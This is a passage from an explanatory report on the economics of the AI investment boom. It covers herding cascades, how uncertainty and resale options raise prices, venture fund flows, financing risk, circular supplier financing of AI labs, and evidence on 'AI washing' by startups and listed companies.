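A hundred investors may then back the startup based on two people's research and perhaps a coin toss. Two early refusals would likewise have set off a cascade of refusals. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten investors is below 0.1%. By the Bikhchandani formula, the crowd settles on the right decision about 63% of the time, hardly better than one investor working alone. If 101 investors had pooled their research and followed the majority, they would have been right about 98% of the time.

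A respected early investor makes herding worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), shows that if everyone knows the first person has slightly better information, the second person copies at once, and the whole crowd relies on a single opinion. A famous venture firm that leads a round could have this effect. Overconfident investors can help counter it, because they act on their own research and so reveal it to others.

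Cascades are also fragile because everyone in one knows that it rests on little information. A modest piece of public news can make the next investor rely on her own research again. This is one explanation for how many investors can change their minds within days, although a quick reversal alone does not prove that there was a cascade.

Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a field experiment in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices over their own information. But cascades of copying require investors to have only a few options. If investors can adjust the amount they invest or the price they offer, later investors can learn more from their actions about what they know. A venture round at a fixed price, which an investor either joins or declines, comes closer to this condition than a stock market does. Venture investors also talk to each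 other, and they have another reason to follow a crowd, since a company with many backers is less likely to run out of money (financing risk).

### What one percentage point of belief is worth

A company may be worth $500 billion in ten years or nothing at all, and investors require a return of 20% a year. At that rate, money multiplies by 1.2^10, or about 6.19, over ten years. If investors put the chance of success at 1%, the company is worth 0.01 × $500 billion ÷ 6.19 today, or about $0.81 billion. If they put it at 2%, the price they will pay doubles to about $1.62 billion.

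It would take years to learn whether the company succeeded, and even then the outcome would be little help in judging which estimate was better. If it failed, someone who gave it a 1% chance of success would have expected failure with 99% probability, and someone who gave it 2% would have expected failure with 98% probability. A hundred similar companies would not settle the question, because the probability that all of them fail is 37% if the true chance of success is 1%, and still 13% if it is 2%. Sales figures and product tests arrive sooner, but somebody has to judge what they imply about an outcome ten years away, and a story can easily influence that judgment.

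A story can also raise the price by making investors expect the payoff sooner. If the $500 billion arrives in seven years instead of ten, a 1% chance of it is worth $1.40 billion, or 73% more, even though investors are no more confident of success. Forecasts that general AI is near raise prices partly in this way. The required return matters just as much as the date. If higher interest rates push it to 25% a year, the original 1% chance is worth only $0.54 billion, a third less, even if investors believe the story as much as before.

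### Why uncertainty can raise a price

Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, argue that uncertainty about a young company's growth rate can make the company more valuable, because growth compounds. A company that grows by 10% a year for ten years ends up 2.59 times as large. If its growth rate is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, it ends up either the same size or 6.19 times as large, for an average of 3.60. The expected growth rate is 10% in both cases, but uncertainty makes the expected size 39% greater.

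Uncertainty about a company's growth rate raises its expected future size. Suppose the company grows at a constant but unknown rate, compounded continuously, and investors' estimates of that rate form a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The uncertainty then multiplies the expected size after *T* years by exp(s²T²/2). Over ten years, the factor is 1.13 when *s* is 5%, 1.65 when *s* is 10%, and 7.4 when *s* is 20%.

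The uncertainty has to be about the company's long-run growth rate. If growth varies around a known average, with each year independent of the last, good and bad years largely offset each other. The factor is then exp(s²T/2), or only 1.05 over ten years at *s* = 10%. The larger effect fits new technologies best, because investors have so little history for estimating the long-run rate.

Pastor and Veronesi (2004) applied the idea to the internet boom in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* They begin with the standard formula for a share whose dividends grow forever. The price is the next dividend divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is now the return investors require and *g* is the dividend growth rate. If investors require 20% a year and pay 50 times the next dividend, *g* must be 18%. If *g* is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4%, an expected growth rate of 13.06% justifies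 the same price.

That illustration depends heavily on its most optimistic cases. The highest growth rate it assumes is within about 0.014 percentage points of 20%, the rate at which the formula gives an infinite price, and the top tenth of the range of growth rates supplies about two-thirds of the value. For their main result, Pastor and Veronesi use a more careful model, in which a company's extra profits slowly fade and a competitor may end them at any time. They conclude that the uncertainty needed to justify Nasdaq prices in March 2000 was high but plausible.

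Pastor and Veronesi's main evidence is volatility. When long-run growth is uncertain, a small piece of news can move a share's price a long way. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share that pays $1 a year, for which investors require a 10% return. If the payout is equally likely to grow at 1% or 9% a year, the share is worth $55.56. If the odds shift to 60–40 in favour of slow growth, it is worth $46.67, a fall of 16%. The uncertainty needed to explain the Nasdaq's level in 2000 would also roughly explain its volatility. Pastor and Veronesi claim only that the prices can be explained without irrationality, not that investors were fully rational.

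A story that widens the range of possible futures can raise a price even if the average forecast stays the same. "Nobody knows how big this could be" is a reason to pay more if the possible gains are large and investors can lose only what they put in.

### When investors dislike not knowing the odds

Pastor and Veronesi assume that investors can put a probability on each outcome and do not mind being unsure of it, but many people do mind. In *Uncertainty, Investor Sentiment, and Innovation*, Dicks and Fulghieri (2021) study investors who do not know the odds and guard against the worst odds they consider possible. These investors are usually pessimistic about new technology, but they become more optimistic about each startup when they can invest in several at once.

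In a hypothetical example, two startups have rival designs for the same product. An investor believes there is a 60% chance that one of them will succeed, but she doesn't know how that chance divides between them, except that each has at least 10%. If she can invest only in the first, she plans for the worst and values it as if its chance were 10%. If she buys equal stakes in both, she has a 60% chance of owning part of the winner, however the chance is divided. She can then value each startup as if its chance were 30%, three times as much as before, although she has learned nothing new about either.

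Dicks and Fulghieri conclude that a scientific advance may not be enough to start a boom. In their model, a boom begins when a critical mass of startups is seeking money at the same time, so that investors can spread their risk, and it ends when that group of projects is complete. This would explain why one industry can boom while the rest of the economy does not, as biotechnology did around the recession of the early 1990s. It also gives a venture investor with a wide portfolio of AI companies a reason for optimism unrelated to hype. But apparent optimism about many companies could equally come from a cascade or a contagious story, and the model alone does not show which of these caused a particular boom.

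### How rational prices can rise and fall like a bubble

If high prices reflect uncertainty, they should fall as investors learn, and the fall need not mean that the technology has failed. Pastor and Veronesi took the argument further in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), in which prices rise and then fall because the technology succeeds.

When a technology is new, only a few small companies depend on it. If these companies fail, the rest of investors' savings are hardly affected, so investors do not ask for much extra return to bear the risk. Good news about what the technology can do then raises expected profits and prices. With enough good news, the whole economy starts to adopt the technology. From then on, a disappointment would hurt wages, pensions and most other shares at the same time. Investors can no longer escape the risk by spreading their money, so they demand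 a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay today.

The growth formula shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose a share will pay a $1 dividend next year, and investors expect dividends to grow 5% a year and require a 10% return. The share is worth $20. Good news raises expected growth to 6%, and the price rises to $25. As the technology spreads, the required return rises to 12%, and the price drops to $16.67. The share now costs less than it did at the start, even though expected dividend growth is higher.

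In hindsight, the rise and fall in prices would look like a bubble, but investors at the time could not have profited from the pattern because they did not know whether the technology would prove good enough to spread. Technologies that fail early never get that far, so a history of only the successful ones makes the rise and fall look more predictable than it was. Advisor Perspectives applies the theory to AI and concludes that prices will fall relative to earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer, though the theory does not predict when this will happen or imply that the boom must end badly.

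### Paying for the chance to resell

José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong described a different kind of boom in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003). In their model, investors disagree, and each group trusts its own source of information too much. A buyer may then pay more than she thinks a share is worth, because a more optimistic investor may want it later.

Suppose Ana and Ben both value a share at $100 today. In a year, each will revise that estimate to $80 or $120, with equal odds and independently of the other. If Ana had to keep the share, she would pay $100, the average of her two possible future estimates. But she can sell it to Ben if he values it more than she does. There is a 75% chance that at least one of them will value the share at $120, and a 25% chance that both will value it at $80. Ignoring interest, the share is therefore worth $110 to her today, $10 more than if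 she couldn't resell it.

Greater disagreement makes this extra amount larger. If the estimates could move to $60 or $140, Ana would pay $120, even if she and Ben expect no higher value on average. A story can therefore raise the price by dividing investors as well as by convincing them.

The result depends on pessimists being unable to push the price down. In a stock market they can often do so by *short selling*, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. Somebody who thinks an unlisted AI company is worth half its price usually has nobody to borrow shares from and no open market to sell them in, and the company may have to approve any transfer. Sceptics can only stay out, which does not lower the price as long as enough believers fill the round. A story about a private company therefore needs to reach only a few investors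 with enough money, rather than 80% of all investors. Sceptics can bet against listed companies with ties to AI, such as chipmakers, but those may do well even if a particular startup fails.

The resale half of the theory applies less well to private companies. Ana can sell as soon as Ben becomes more optimistic, but a venture fund often has to wait years for an exit or for a company to allow a sale of existing shares, which makes the resale option less valuable. A fund with a ten-year life must still sell eventually, so its managers have to consider what the next buyer will believe as well as what the company will earn.

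### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

High and volatile prices do not help to choose between these theories, since both predict them. Pastor and Veronesi criticised earlier work on short selling because it did not show that the effect was large enough to explain Nasdaq prices, and because it left their volatility unexplained. The second complaint does not apply to Scheinkman and Xiong, in whose model changing disagreements make prices volatile. The theories differ on other points:

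| Evidence | If prices reflect rational learning | If buyers pay for resale |
|---|---|---|
| Trading while prices are high | Need not be heavy | Heavy |
| Short selling becomes easier, with no other news | Little change in price | Price falls |
| Price that buyers would pay if they could never resell | About the same | Lower |
| Link between the technology's shares and the whole market | Grows stronger as the technology spreads | No particular change |
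| Later returns, with failed technologies included | Fair for the risk | Low |

Short selling probably provides the cleanest test. Contracts normally stop early shareholders from selling for some months after a stock-market listing, and when these contracts expire, many more shares become available to buy or borrow. The expiry date is public in advance, so investors learn nothing new about the company's future profits when it arrives. If prices fell around such dates at many companies, and fell furthest where short selling had been hardest, this would favour Scheinkman and Xiong's explanation. Heavy trading is weaker evidence, because people also trade to raise cash or rebalance their portfolios.

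Returns are harder to interpret. Flynn and Sastry found that optimistic companies had poor share returns afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the view that investors price everything correctly. But their finding covers companies of every kind, not just those working on new technologies. Anyone who measures the returns on new technologies also has to include the ones that failed, and few people keep records of those.

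Most of these tests are not yet possible for unlisted companies. A startup may get a new price only once a year or so, from a handful of investors, and nobody records what the sceptics would have paid. Before the outcome is known, researchers could ask the buyers how much they would offer if they had to hold the shares until the company paid out its profits. An answer well below the price of the round would mean they were counting on selling to a later buyer.

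## How rising valuations draw in more money

A high price in one funding round can help raise the price in the next. It increases the reported value of earlier investors' shares, which makes it easier for their managers to raise bigger funds. Those funds then compete for a limited number of promising companies and push prices up again.

### From a new price to a larger fund

Suppose a fund pays $4 million for a fifth of a startup. Two years later, another firm invests $20 million at a pre-money valuation of $80 million. The new shares reduce the first fund's stake to 16%, but 16% of a company valued at $100 million is $16 million. The fund can report that its investment has quadrupled in value, although it has received no cash and nobody has offered to buy its shares.

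That gain helps when the manager starts raising the next fund. Gompers and Lerner (1998) found that new US venture funds attracted larger commitments when recent returns had been high. They measured returns by the market value of shares in companies that had gone public. Managers' own estimates are easier to inflate. Institutional Investor's *Here's More Evidence That Private Equity Managers Inflate Fund Values* describes research by Brian Baik of Harvard Business School on private equity, which includes venture capital and company buyouts. He found that firms with weaker reputations inflate the reported value of their funds while they are raising money.

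During the 2021 boom, managers went back to their limited partners sooner and asked for more money. According to TrueBridge's *State of Venture Capital*, the median new fund was a record 64% larger than the same manager's previous one. The time between funds had shrunk from 3.3 years in 2013 to 2.5 years. After 2.5 years a fund has usually sold very little of its portfolio, so limited partners had to judge many managers on paper gains.

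Limited partners' own allocation rules also bring more money into venture capital. In their research review *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (2021), Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a pension fund that aims to keep 15% of its money in venture capital. Say it has $10 billion, including $1.5 billion in venture funds. If its other investments rise by 20%, its total grows to $11.7 billion and the venture share drops to 12.8%. It must move another $255 million into venture capital to get back to 15%, even if it has learned nothing new about startups. If its other investments fall by 20% instead, it has $255 million too much in venture capital and will probably cut its new commitments.

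New money tends to reach venture capital late. Returns in a given year come mostly from investments that funds made seven to ten years earlier, and funds need several years to invest new commitments. Gompers and Lerner (2003), in *Short-Term America Revisited?*, explain how this delay can make a boom go too far. When a technology such as the internet suddenly creates many good startups, the supply of venture money hardly changes at first. Funds already in the market have more good startups to choose from and earn exceptional returns. Those returns attract a large amount of new money, much of which arrives after the best opportunities have gone. Flows are also slow to fall. After the stock market crash of 1987, many investors wanted to cut back, but flows into venture funds kept rising until the end of 1989.

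### What the extra money does to prices

Venture firms can raise money faster than they can train new partners. Gompers and Lerner observed that rapidly growing firms often make larger investments rather than more investments, and share fewer deals with other firms. Firms therefore compete for each deal with more money.

Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals?*, studied valuations of more than 4,000 startups from 1987 to 1995. They found that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised valuations by between 7% and 20%, according to a summary by Janeway and colleagues. A promising technology could attract money and raise prices at the same time, so the researchers also looked at money going into buyout funds, which buy established companies, largely with debt. Pension funds often set one budget for buyouts and venture capital together, so venture funds tend to receive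 more when buyout funds do, even if startups have not become more promising. Valuations also rose with the part of venture funding that moved with buyout funding. Startups with higher valuations did not seem to be more successful later, which suggests that investors were paying more for companies of the same quality.

On these estimates, the loop can amplify a boom but probably can't sustain one alone. If doubling the money invested raises prices by 20%, that 20% rise would have to attract another doubling for the boom to continue at the same strength. Something else also has to drive it, such as good news about the technology, low interest rates or a spreading story. However, the estimates come from a much smaller market than today's, and prices may respond more strongly when investors all want shares in the same few companies. The *Q2 2021 PitchBook NVCA Venture Monitor* (2021) attributed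 most of that year's boom to more money competing for a fixed set of investments. Late-stage startups raised $108.8 billion in six months, almost as much as in all of 2020.

Rising stock prices are one thing that draws in venture money, because venture investors hope to sell their stakes on the stock market. In *Venture capital investment cycles* (2008), Gompers, Kovner, Lerner and Scharfstein studied how venture firms responded to stock market signals between 1975 and 1998. When an industry's prospects improved, the firms with the most experience in that industry increased their investment the most, and these investments did no worse than their others. Janeway and colleagues take this as evidence that experienced investors were responding sensibly to real opportunities. But the study ends before the internet crash, so it leaves out the period when experienced investors were most likely to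 have made mistakes. Janeway and colleagues also cite Kaplan and Schoar, who found that returns tend to be lower after many new funds start during a boom. Latecomers may bear most of the losses from these booms.

In 2026, startup valuations have risen fastest in AI. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) cites PitchBook figures that put the median step-up, a company's valuation divided by its valuation in the previous round, at 2.2 for AI companies and 1.6 for other startups. At Series A, AI companies' pre-money valuations were about twice those of other startups, and from Series D onwards they were 6.6 times as high.

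The frontier labs' valuations have jumped even further. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, $300 billion in March 2025 and $500 billion that October. Anthropic's valuation grew 5.3 times in eight months, which would take it from $183 billion in September 2025 to roughly $970 billion. Its revenue was growing just as quickly, by about sixfold in eight months at the average pace of the year to the second quarter of 2026, so investors were paying no more for each dollar of sales than before. That makes the rise look less like a runaway loop, although investors were still assuming that a much larger company could keep growing.

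### When later investors do not appear

A startup can meet all its targets and still fail because nobody funds its next round. Investors call this *financing risk*. Consider a company with a 10% chance of becoming worth $1 billion. If it were sure to get all the money it needs, it would be worth $100 million today, ignoring the delay and the share that later investors take. But suppose it needs two more rounds. If each is available with a probability of 0.9, the company is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × $100 million, or $81 million. If the probability is 0.6, it is worth only $36 million, even though its technology, staff and customers are the same.

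Suppose an investor has to put in $50 million today to keep the company alive until those rounds. The investment makes sense if each later round has more than about a 71% chance of happening. If investors expect others to stay away, each of them sensibly stays away too, and the company closes, which seems to confirm their fears. The company gets its money if they expect others to invest. Expectations about future funding are therefore partly self-fulfilling, but optimism can only keep the company alive. It would still have a 90% chance of failing even if both rounds were guaranteed.

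Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) formalized this idea in *Financing Risk and Innovation*. Investors in their model use a public signal, such as news about the economy or an invention, to guess whether others will fund startups in the next period. Whichever guess investors share can come true because they act on it. The model explains how investors respond to changes in the signal, but not what causes those changes.

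An investor could remove the risk of a funding drought by handing over all the money at the start, but then could not stop if an early test failed. Suppose two startups each need $10 million for a test and another $40 million to build a product. The conventional startup has a 20% chance of failing its test, and the radical one has a 90% chance. Waiting for the result before paying the $40 million saves an average of $8 million on the conventional startup and $36 million on the radical one. Because paying up front costs so much more for radical startups, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that fear of a funding drought hurts the most original companies most, and that very new technologies may need a boom to get started.

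After the internet crash, venture firms with more money in information technology became more likely to stop funding their companies in unrelated fields, such as biotechnology, according to a study by Townsend that Janeway and colleagues cite.

Chen (2025), in *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, examined whether the fear of a funding shortage is enough to harm startups. Chen had a language model score newspaper articles for signs that a startup would struggle to raise money, trained smaller models on those scores, and applied them to 4.1 million articles about US startups. The result is an estimated probability that a startup's future funding will be limited. This probability drops when a startup closes a round but climbs back within two quarters.

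Chen then studied startups that had raised money in the previous six quarters, so most were not yet short of cash. To separate the fear of losing funding from the startups' own problems, Chen used changes in the score that followed economy-wide shocks, such as sudden swings in oil prices. A rise of 0.1 in the score led to 8% fewer patents and 19.9% slower growth in employment. It also raised the chance of failure by 0.55 percentage points, nearly three times the usual quarterly failure rate. That is a surprisingly large effect on companies that had recently raised money. The shocks may also have hurt startups directly, for instance by making customers delay orders, in which case fear explains only part of the effect.

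### Whether booms fund bolder companies or worse ones

Startups that begin in booms fail more often. This could be because investors are careless or because they take bigger risks, since risky projects fail more often even when they are worth trying. If investors are taking bigger risks, some of the surviving startups should be bigger successes than usual, whereas carelessness should make even the survivors do worse.

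Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested this on 12,285 US startups that received their first seed or Series A round between 1985 and 2004, and followed them through 2010. They divided the 20 years into three periods and counted a quarter as hot if more startups got their first funding than in the median quarter of its period. On average, 213 startups got their first funding in a hot quarter and 95 in a cold one.

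| Outcome | First funded in a hot quarter | First funded in a cold quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Listed on a stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average pre-money value at listing | $376M | $200M |
| Patents filed within three years of first funding, listed companies only | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent, listed companies only | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The researchers then compared startups while holding constant their industry, period and other characteristics. When investors funded 10% more startups in a quarter, each startup's chance of failure was about 1.4 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 27%. Those that listed were worth 2.1% more, or about $6.5 million. They also had 2.2% more patents and 1.6% more citations per patent. The number of startups funded varies by far more than 10% between quarters. Moving from a quarter at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th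 raises the chance of failure from 20% to 35% and the value at listing by $54 million. Without the startups first funded from 1998 to 2000, the effect on failure falls by more than half, but the effect on listing value hardly changes.

The same venture firms made riskier investments in hot quarters than in cold ones, so newcomers were not the only cause of the added risk. In hot quarters, firms that had made at least five investments in the previous two years had more failures but also bigger successes. Less experienced firms had just as many extra failures, but their successes were not clearly larger.

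Money might flow in because there are good opportunities that also happen to be risky. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used buyout fundraising from five to eight quarters earlier, a method similar to Gompers and Lerner's. The effect on listing value more than doubled, to 4.6% for every 10% more startups funded. This suggests that the money itself changes what investors choose. Startups funded in hot quarters were also younger and had fewer investors for the amount they raised, which is consistent with investors worrying less about later rounds.

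The results support the claim that booms fund bolder companies, but they don't show that boom investments pay better. Before adjustment, value at listing averaged $37.6 million per startup first funded in a hot quarter (10% listed, at an average of $376 million) and $26 million per startup first funded in a cold one. Much of that gap reflects when the companies listed and how much money they had raised. After adjusting for these factors, companies from hot quarters were still worth $54 million more at listing. That is about 17% of the average value at listing, too little to make up for their lower listing rate (10%, against 13% for startups from cold quarters). This rough calculation leaves out acquired companies and any benefit to society from the startups' inventions.

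Some of the evidence that booms fund worse companies comes from startups that were nearly copies of one another. Gompers and Lerner describe how venture firms backed 19 makers of computer disk drives in the early 1980s. The industry's sales grew from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983, but the average listed disk-drive maker lost 68% of its value between October 1983 and December 1984. Rival startups often duplicated one another's research, bid for the same engineers and sued one another over patents.

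Gompers and Lerner also compared venture money with patents in 20 manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992. A dollar of venture capital produced about 15% fewer patents in the most overheated cases, which they defined as the top 1% of industry-years by venture investment. That top 1% is only about six cases, so it is weak evidence about booms in general.

Both claims may be true, because a boom could produce more inventive winners and still waste a larger share of the money invested. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf counted patents only at companies that went public, while Gompers and Lerner measured what an industry got for all its venture money, including the money that went to failures and imitators.

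A study by Bernstein and others, which Janeway and colleagues describe, found that since 2014 large late-stage rounds have become more common while fewer startups have received early-stage funding. The decline was greatest in the industries that received the most late-stage money. If a few late-stage investors will put huge sums into a few companies, early investors have reason to back the same likely favourites instead of trying many different approaches. Very large rounds have taken most of the money in 2026, so the AI boom may fund fewer experiments than its total funding suggests.

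### When paper values mislead

The better terms that new investors get can inflate a headline valuation considerably. Suppose a company is equally likely to sell for $1 billion or $200 million, so it is worth $600 million on average. An investor pays $100 million for 10% of the shares and the right to take her $100 million back, before anyone else is paid, instead of 10% of the sale price. She gets $100 million whether the company sells for $1 billion and she takes her 10%, or it sells for $200 million and she takes her money back. Ignoring interest, $100 million is a fair price for her shares. But because $100 million bought 10% of the company, the headline valuation is $1 billion, two-thirds more than the company is worth.

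In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) based their estimate of a roughly 50% overstatement on legal filings, which they used to value such terms at 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They found that 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion, and that 14 had reported valuations more than twice their fair value. In 30% of the companies, the newest investors would be repaid before all others, and in 24% they could block a stock-market listing at a lower price. Common shares, which founders and employees usually hold, had none of these protections and were overvalued by 56%. A fund that values its older, less protected shares at the latest price will overstate its gains in the same way, so its limited partners will see better results than the fund has earned.

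Paper values also go out of date. Dina reports the discounts at which investors in 2026 could buy existing shares on Forge, a resale platform for private companies:

| Year of the company's last funding round | Median discount to that round's price |
|---|---|
| 2026 | None |
| 2025 | 4.7% |
| 2022 | 54.1% |
| 2021 | 59.1% |

At a 59.1% discount, a share that cost $100 in 2021 sells for about $41. PitchBook attributes the discount to buyers having no recent price to go by and often being unable to see the company's accounts. Many of the companies that have not raised money since 2021 are ones that investors have turned down, so Dina probably goes too far in concluding that two companies with the same revenue differ only in the year of their last round. Prices in 2021 were also unusually high. The bank Capital One later bought Brex, a financial technology company, for $5.2 billion, 58% less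 than its $12.3 billion valuation in early 2022, which suggests that such discounts can be realistic.

Buyers may be copying the price of the latest round, so the lack of a discount on companies that raised money in 2026 doesn't show that their prices are right. In 2021, PitchBook-NVCA attributed part of the surge in early-stage deals to investors getting better at evaluating startups, which the 59.1% discount now makes hard to believe.

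### Suppliers that invest in their customers

The largest AI deals are too big for venture funds alone, and much of the labs' money has come from big technology companies, which record gains on these investments in their own accounts. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion in pre-tax gains on its stake in Anthropic.

Some of these investors also sell to the labs. In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind in November 2025. Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, which would run on Nvidia's chips.

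Defenders of such deals can point out that suppliers have long financed their customers. Tractor and aircraft makers, for example, lend buyers the money to pay for their machines. Microsoft and Nvidia took shares instead of a promise of repayment, so they share the loss if Anthropic fails and the gain if it succeeds. Their investment covers at most half of the purchases, so Anthropic has to find at least $15 billion elsewhere. A supplier can also see how much computing its customer uses, which few other investors can.

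Critics worry that chipmakers' investments in their customers make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its cash back and reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in gross profit. In effect, it has traded the chips for shares in the lab. The profit is real if the shares are worth $10 billion, but if they turn out to be worthless, the chipmaker has lost $3 billion on a deal that it first reported as a $7 billion profit. In the meantime, its shareholders may take the sales as proof of demand for AI and bid up its shares, which makes further investments easier. In a slump, the chipmaker would lose sales just as its shares in the lab lost value.

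Circular financing can push up the labs' valuations too. A supplier that overpays for a lab's shares by $1 billion still comes out ahead if the deal brings orders that earn it $3 billion in profit. A venture fund gets no such orders, so it may be overpaying if it accepts the supplier's price.

Whether the demand is real depends on who ends up paying for the computing. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue was only five-eighths of its computing bill, so investors had to cover at least three-eighths. In the first half of 2026, revenue was enough to cover the bill twice. The critics' description fits 2025 fairly well but not 2026. It could fit again if sales stop growing, because even the lowest estimate of Anthropic's computing commitments equals nearly eight years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

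## Evidence that the AI label itself raises money

Investors pay more for AI companies than for other companies, but that may be because AI companies are better businesses. To test whether the story itself attracts investment, researchers look for cases in which a company changes its story but not its business. Companies that added ".com" to their names during the internet boom of the late 1990s are an unusually clear example.

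### A new name for the same business

In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 listed companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. They used an *event study*, which compares how a share moves around an announcement with how it would normally have moved. If a share rises 8% on a day when the market's movement would predict a 1% rise, its abnormal return is 7%. Adding up the daily abnormal returns and averaging the totals over many companies removes most of the effect of news unrelated to the name.

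Abnormal returns came to about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, or about $37 million for a company worth $50 million. The shares did not fall back afterwards, and the gain was about the same whether a company did a lot of business on the internet or hardly any.

Shares in companies that were already online rose just as much after a name change as shares in companies with no internet business. A new name may have signaled that a company in the second group planned to start an internet business, but investors learned nothing new from the names of companies already online. Publicity is harder to rule out as an explanation, because an announcement may bring a small company to the attention of investors who had never heard of it, and some of them will buy even if the name does not mislead them.

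*Name Changes*, Rau's summary of his research, reports that companies that removed ".com" from their names after the crash had abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. Some of these companies may really have been leaving a failing line of business, which would be good news in itself.

A higher share price brings a company cash only if it sells new shares. Mutual funds are a more direct test because investors give them money. Rau and his co-authors found that funds tend to rename themselves after investment styles that have recently done well. In the year before the change, the funds lost about 5% of their assets to unusual withdrawals. In the year after, they had unusual inflows of about 30%, although they performed no better than before.

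### Press coverage and internet listings

If labels work by exciting people, flattering press coverage might explain why internet shares rose so far. In *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble*, Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues (2009) read 171,488 news items about 458 internet companies that went public and 458 similar non-internet companies. They classed each item as good, neutral or bad news. The press was more positive about the internet companies while prices were rising and more negative while they fell.

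From January 1997 to the market's peak in March 2000, internet shares returned 1,646 percentage points more than other shares. Media coverage explained only 2.9% of that gap, or about 48 points. In an earlier version of the research, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that good news tended to come before higher returns. But it moved internet shares less than other shares, especially during the boom, so investors seem to have partly discounted the hype.

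This is good evidence that the press was not the main cause of the boom, but it does not contradict the name-change study. All 458 internet companies had the label, whether or not their press coverage was favourable. If investors paid extra for anything online, or became enthusiastic because other investors were, counting favourable articles would not reveal it.

Coverage can also have lasting effects even when it contains no real news. *The Long-Run Role of the Media* examines articles published before companies list in the US, when strict rules limit what they may say. Companies that got more coverage were worth more in the long run and had more institutional investors. The relationship held when the researchers used a statistical method designed to account for the possibility that journalists write more about better companies.

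In *Bubbles Talk*, Chen, Bredin and Potì (2023) used market news to forecast bubbles. They measured the amount of news, its tone, how much the tone varied between articles, and how much the articles concentrated on the same topics. They also tracked stories about risk, opportunity and bubbles. Most of these measures helped predict statistical signs of a bubble, and forecasts that used them beat forecasts based only on financial and economic data.

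Chen and colleagues do not claim to show that the stories caused the bubbles. A jump in profits, for example, can produce both cheerful articles and higher prices. One common test for a bubble looks for explosive price growth, which can also happen when a company's prospects are improving that fast.

### Startups with the AI label

The best-known figure on mislabelled AI startups dates from 2019, before ChatGPT. The London venture firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European companies classed as AI startups and found little evidence of AI in 40% of them, according to Barclays (2019), its partner in the report. The business school HEC Paris counts 1,580 real AI companies among them, which would leave 44% without AI.

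Many of the companies did not promote themselves as AI companies; somebody else had given them the label. The result therefore doesn't show that two in five AI startups were lying, although many people read it that way. HEC Paris also reports that companies with the label could attract 15% to 50% more funding than other technology firms, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the technology. A better test would compare the funding of the 1,580 real AI companies with that of the 1,250 or so that had only the label.

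The count is also out of date. A startup can now rent a frontier lab's model and truthfully say that it uses AI, so investors have to ask how much of the product depends on it. In the Financial Express' *Startup 'AI washing' alarm* (2025), Indian venture investors guessed that about three in ten startups exaggerate their AI, and some guessed as many as 60% to 70%.

Sudarmaji (2026), in *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?*, found no funding premium for AI startups. Funding was $115.18 million for AI startups and $117.98 million for the others, and the label made no detectable difference after Sudarmaji adjusted for characteristics such as the number of employees. Adjusting for employees could hide a real effect, because startups that raise more money usually hire more people, but the unadjusted figures are also nearly equal. Startups that have raised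 more than $100 million have a record that investors can examine, so the label may matter less for them than for new companies.

### Talk and action at listed companies

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared what 721 listed US companies said about AI with what they did between 2016 and mid-2024. The sample excludes technology companies because Li wanted companies that use AI rather than sell it. Li counted AI terms in managers' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls, and used ChatGPT to pick out passages about the company's own current investment in AI. Li then compared these statements with the share of each company's jobs that involved AI, worked out from employees' résumés.

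Companies that talked more about AI also had more AI staff, largely because big, well-funded companies did more of both. But when a company talked about AI more than it usually did, its share of AI jobs did not rise over the next two years, although before 2019 more talk had predicted more hiring.

A one-standard-deviation increase in talk about AI, roughly the difference between a company that never mentions it and one in the top 5%, was associated with an extra return of about 0.25% in the three days around an earnings announcement. (Li's text says 0.25 basis points, which would be a hundredth as much, but the size of the other results suggests percent.) A company worth $10 billion would gain $25 million. That gives managers a reason to talk about AI, but the return is tiny compared with the 74% that followed a name change during the internet boom.

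The gain did not last for companies that talked about AI but had no AI staff over the following year. For each standard deviation increase in AI talk, their shares did about 1.2% worse over 360 days, while shares of other companies that talked about AI did about 1.4% better. Li concludes that investors eventually punish empty talk. But some of these companies may have run into trouble that both hurt their shares and stopped them from building an AI team.

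Li also found that, after ChatGPT's release, companies whose chief executives stood to gain most from a higher share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose chief executives stood to gain least. AI hiring hardly differed between the two groups. This fits the idea that managers talk about AI to lift the share price. But chief executives with the most to gain often run large companies, which may have had more reason to discuss ChatGPT.

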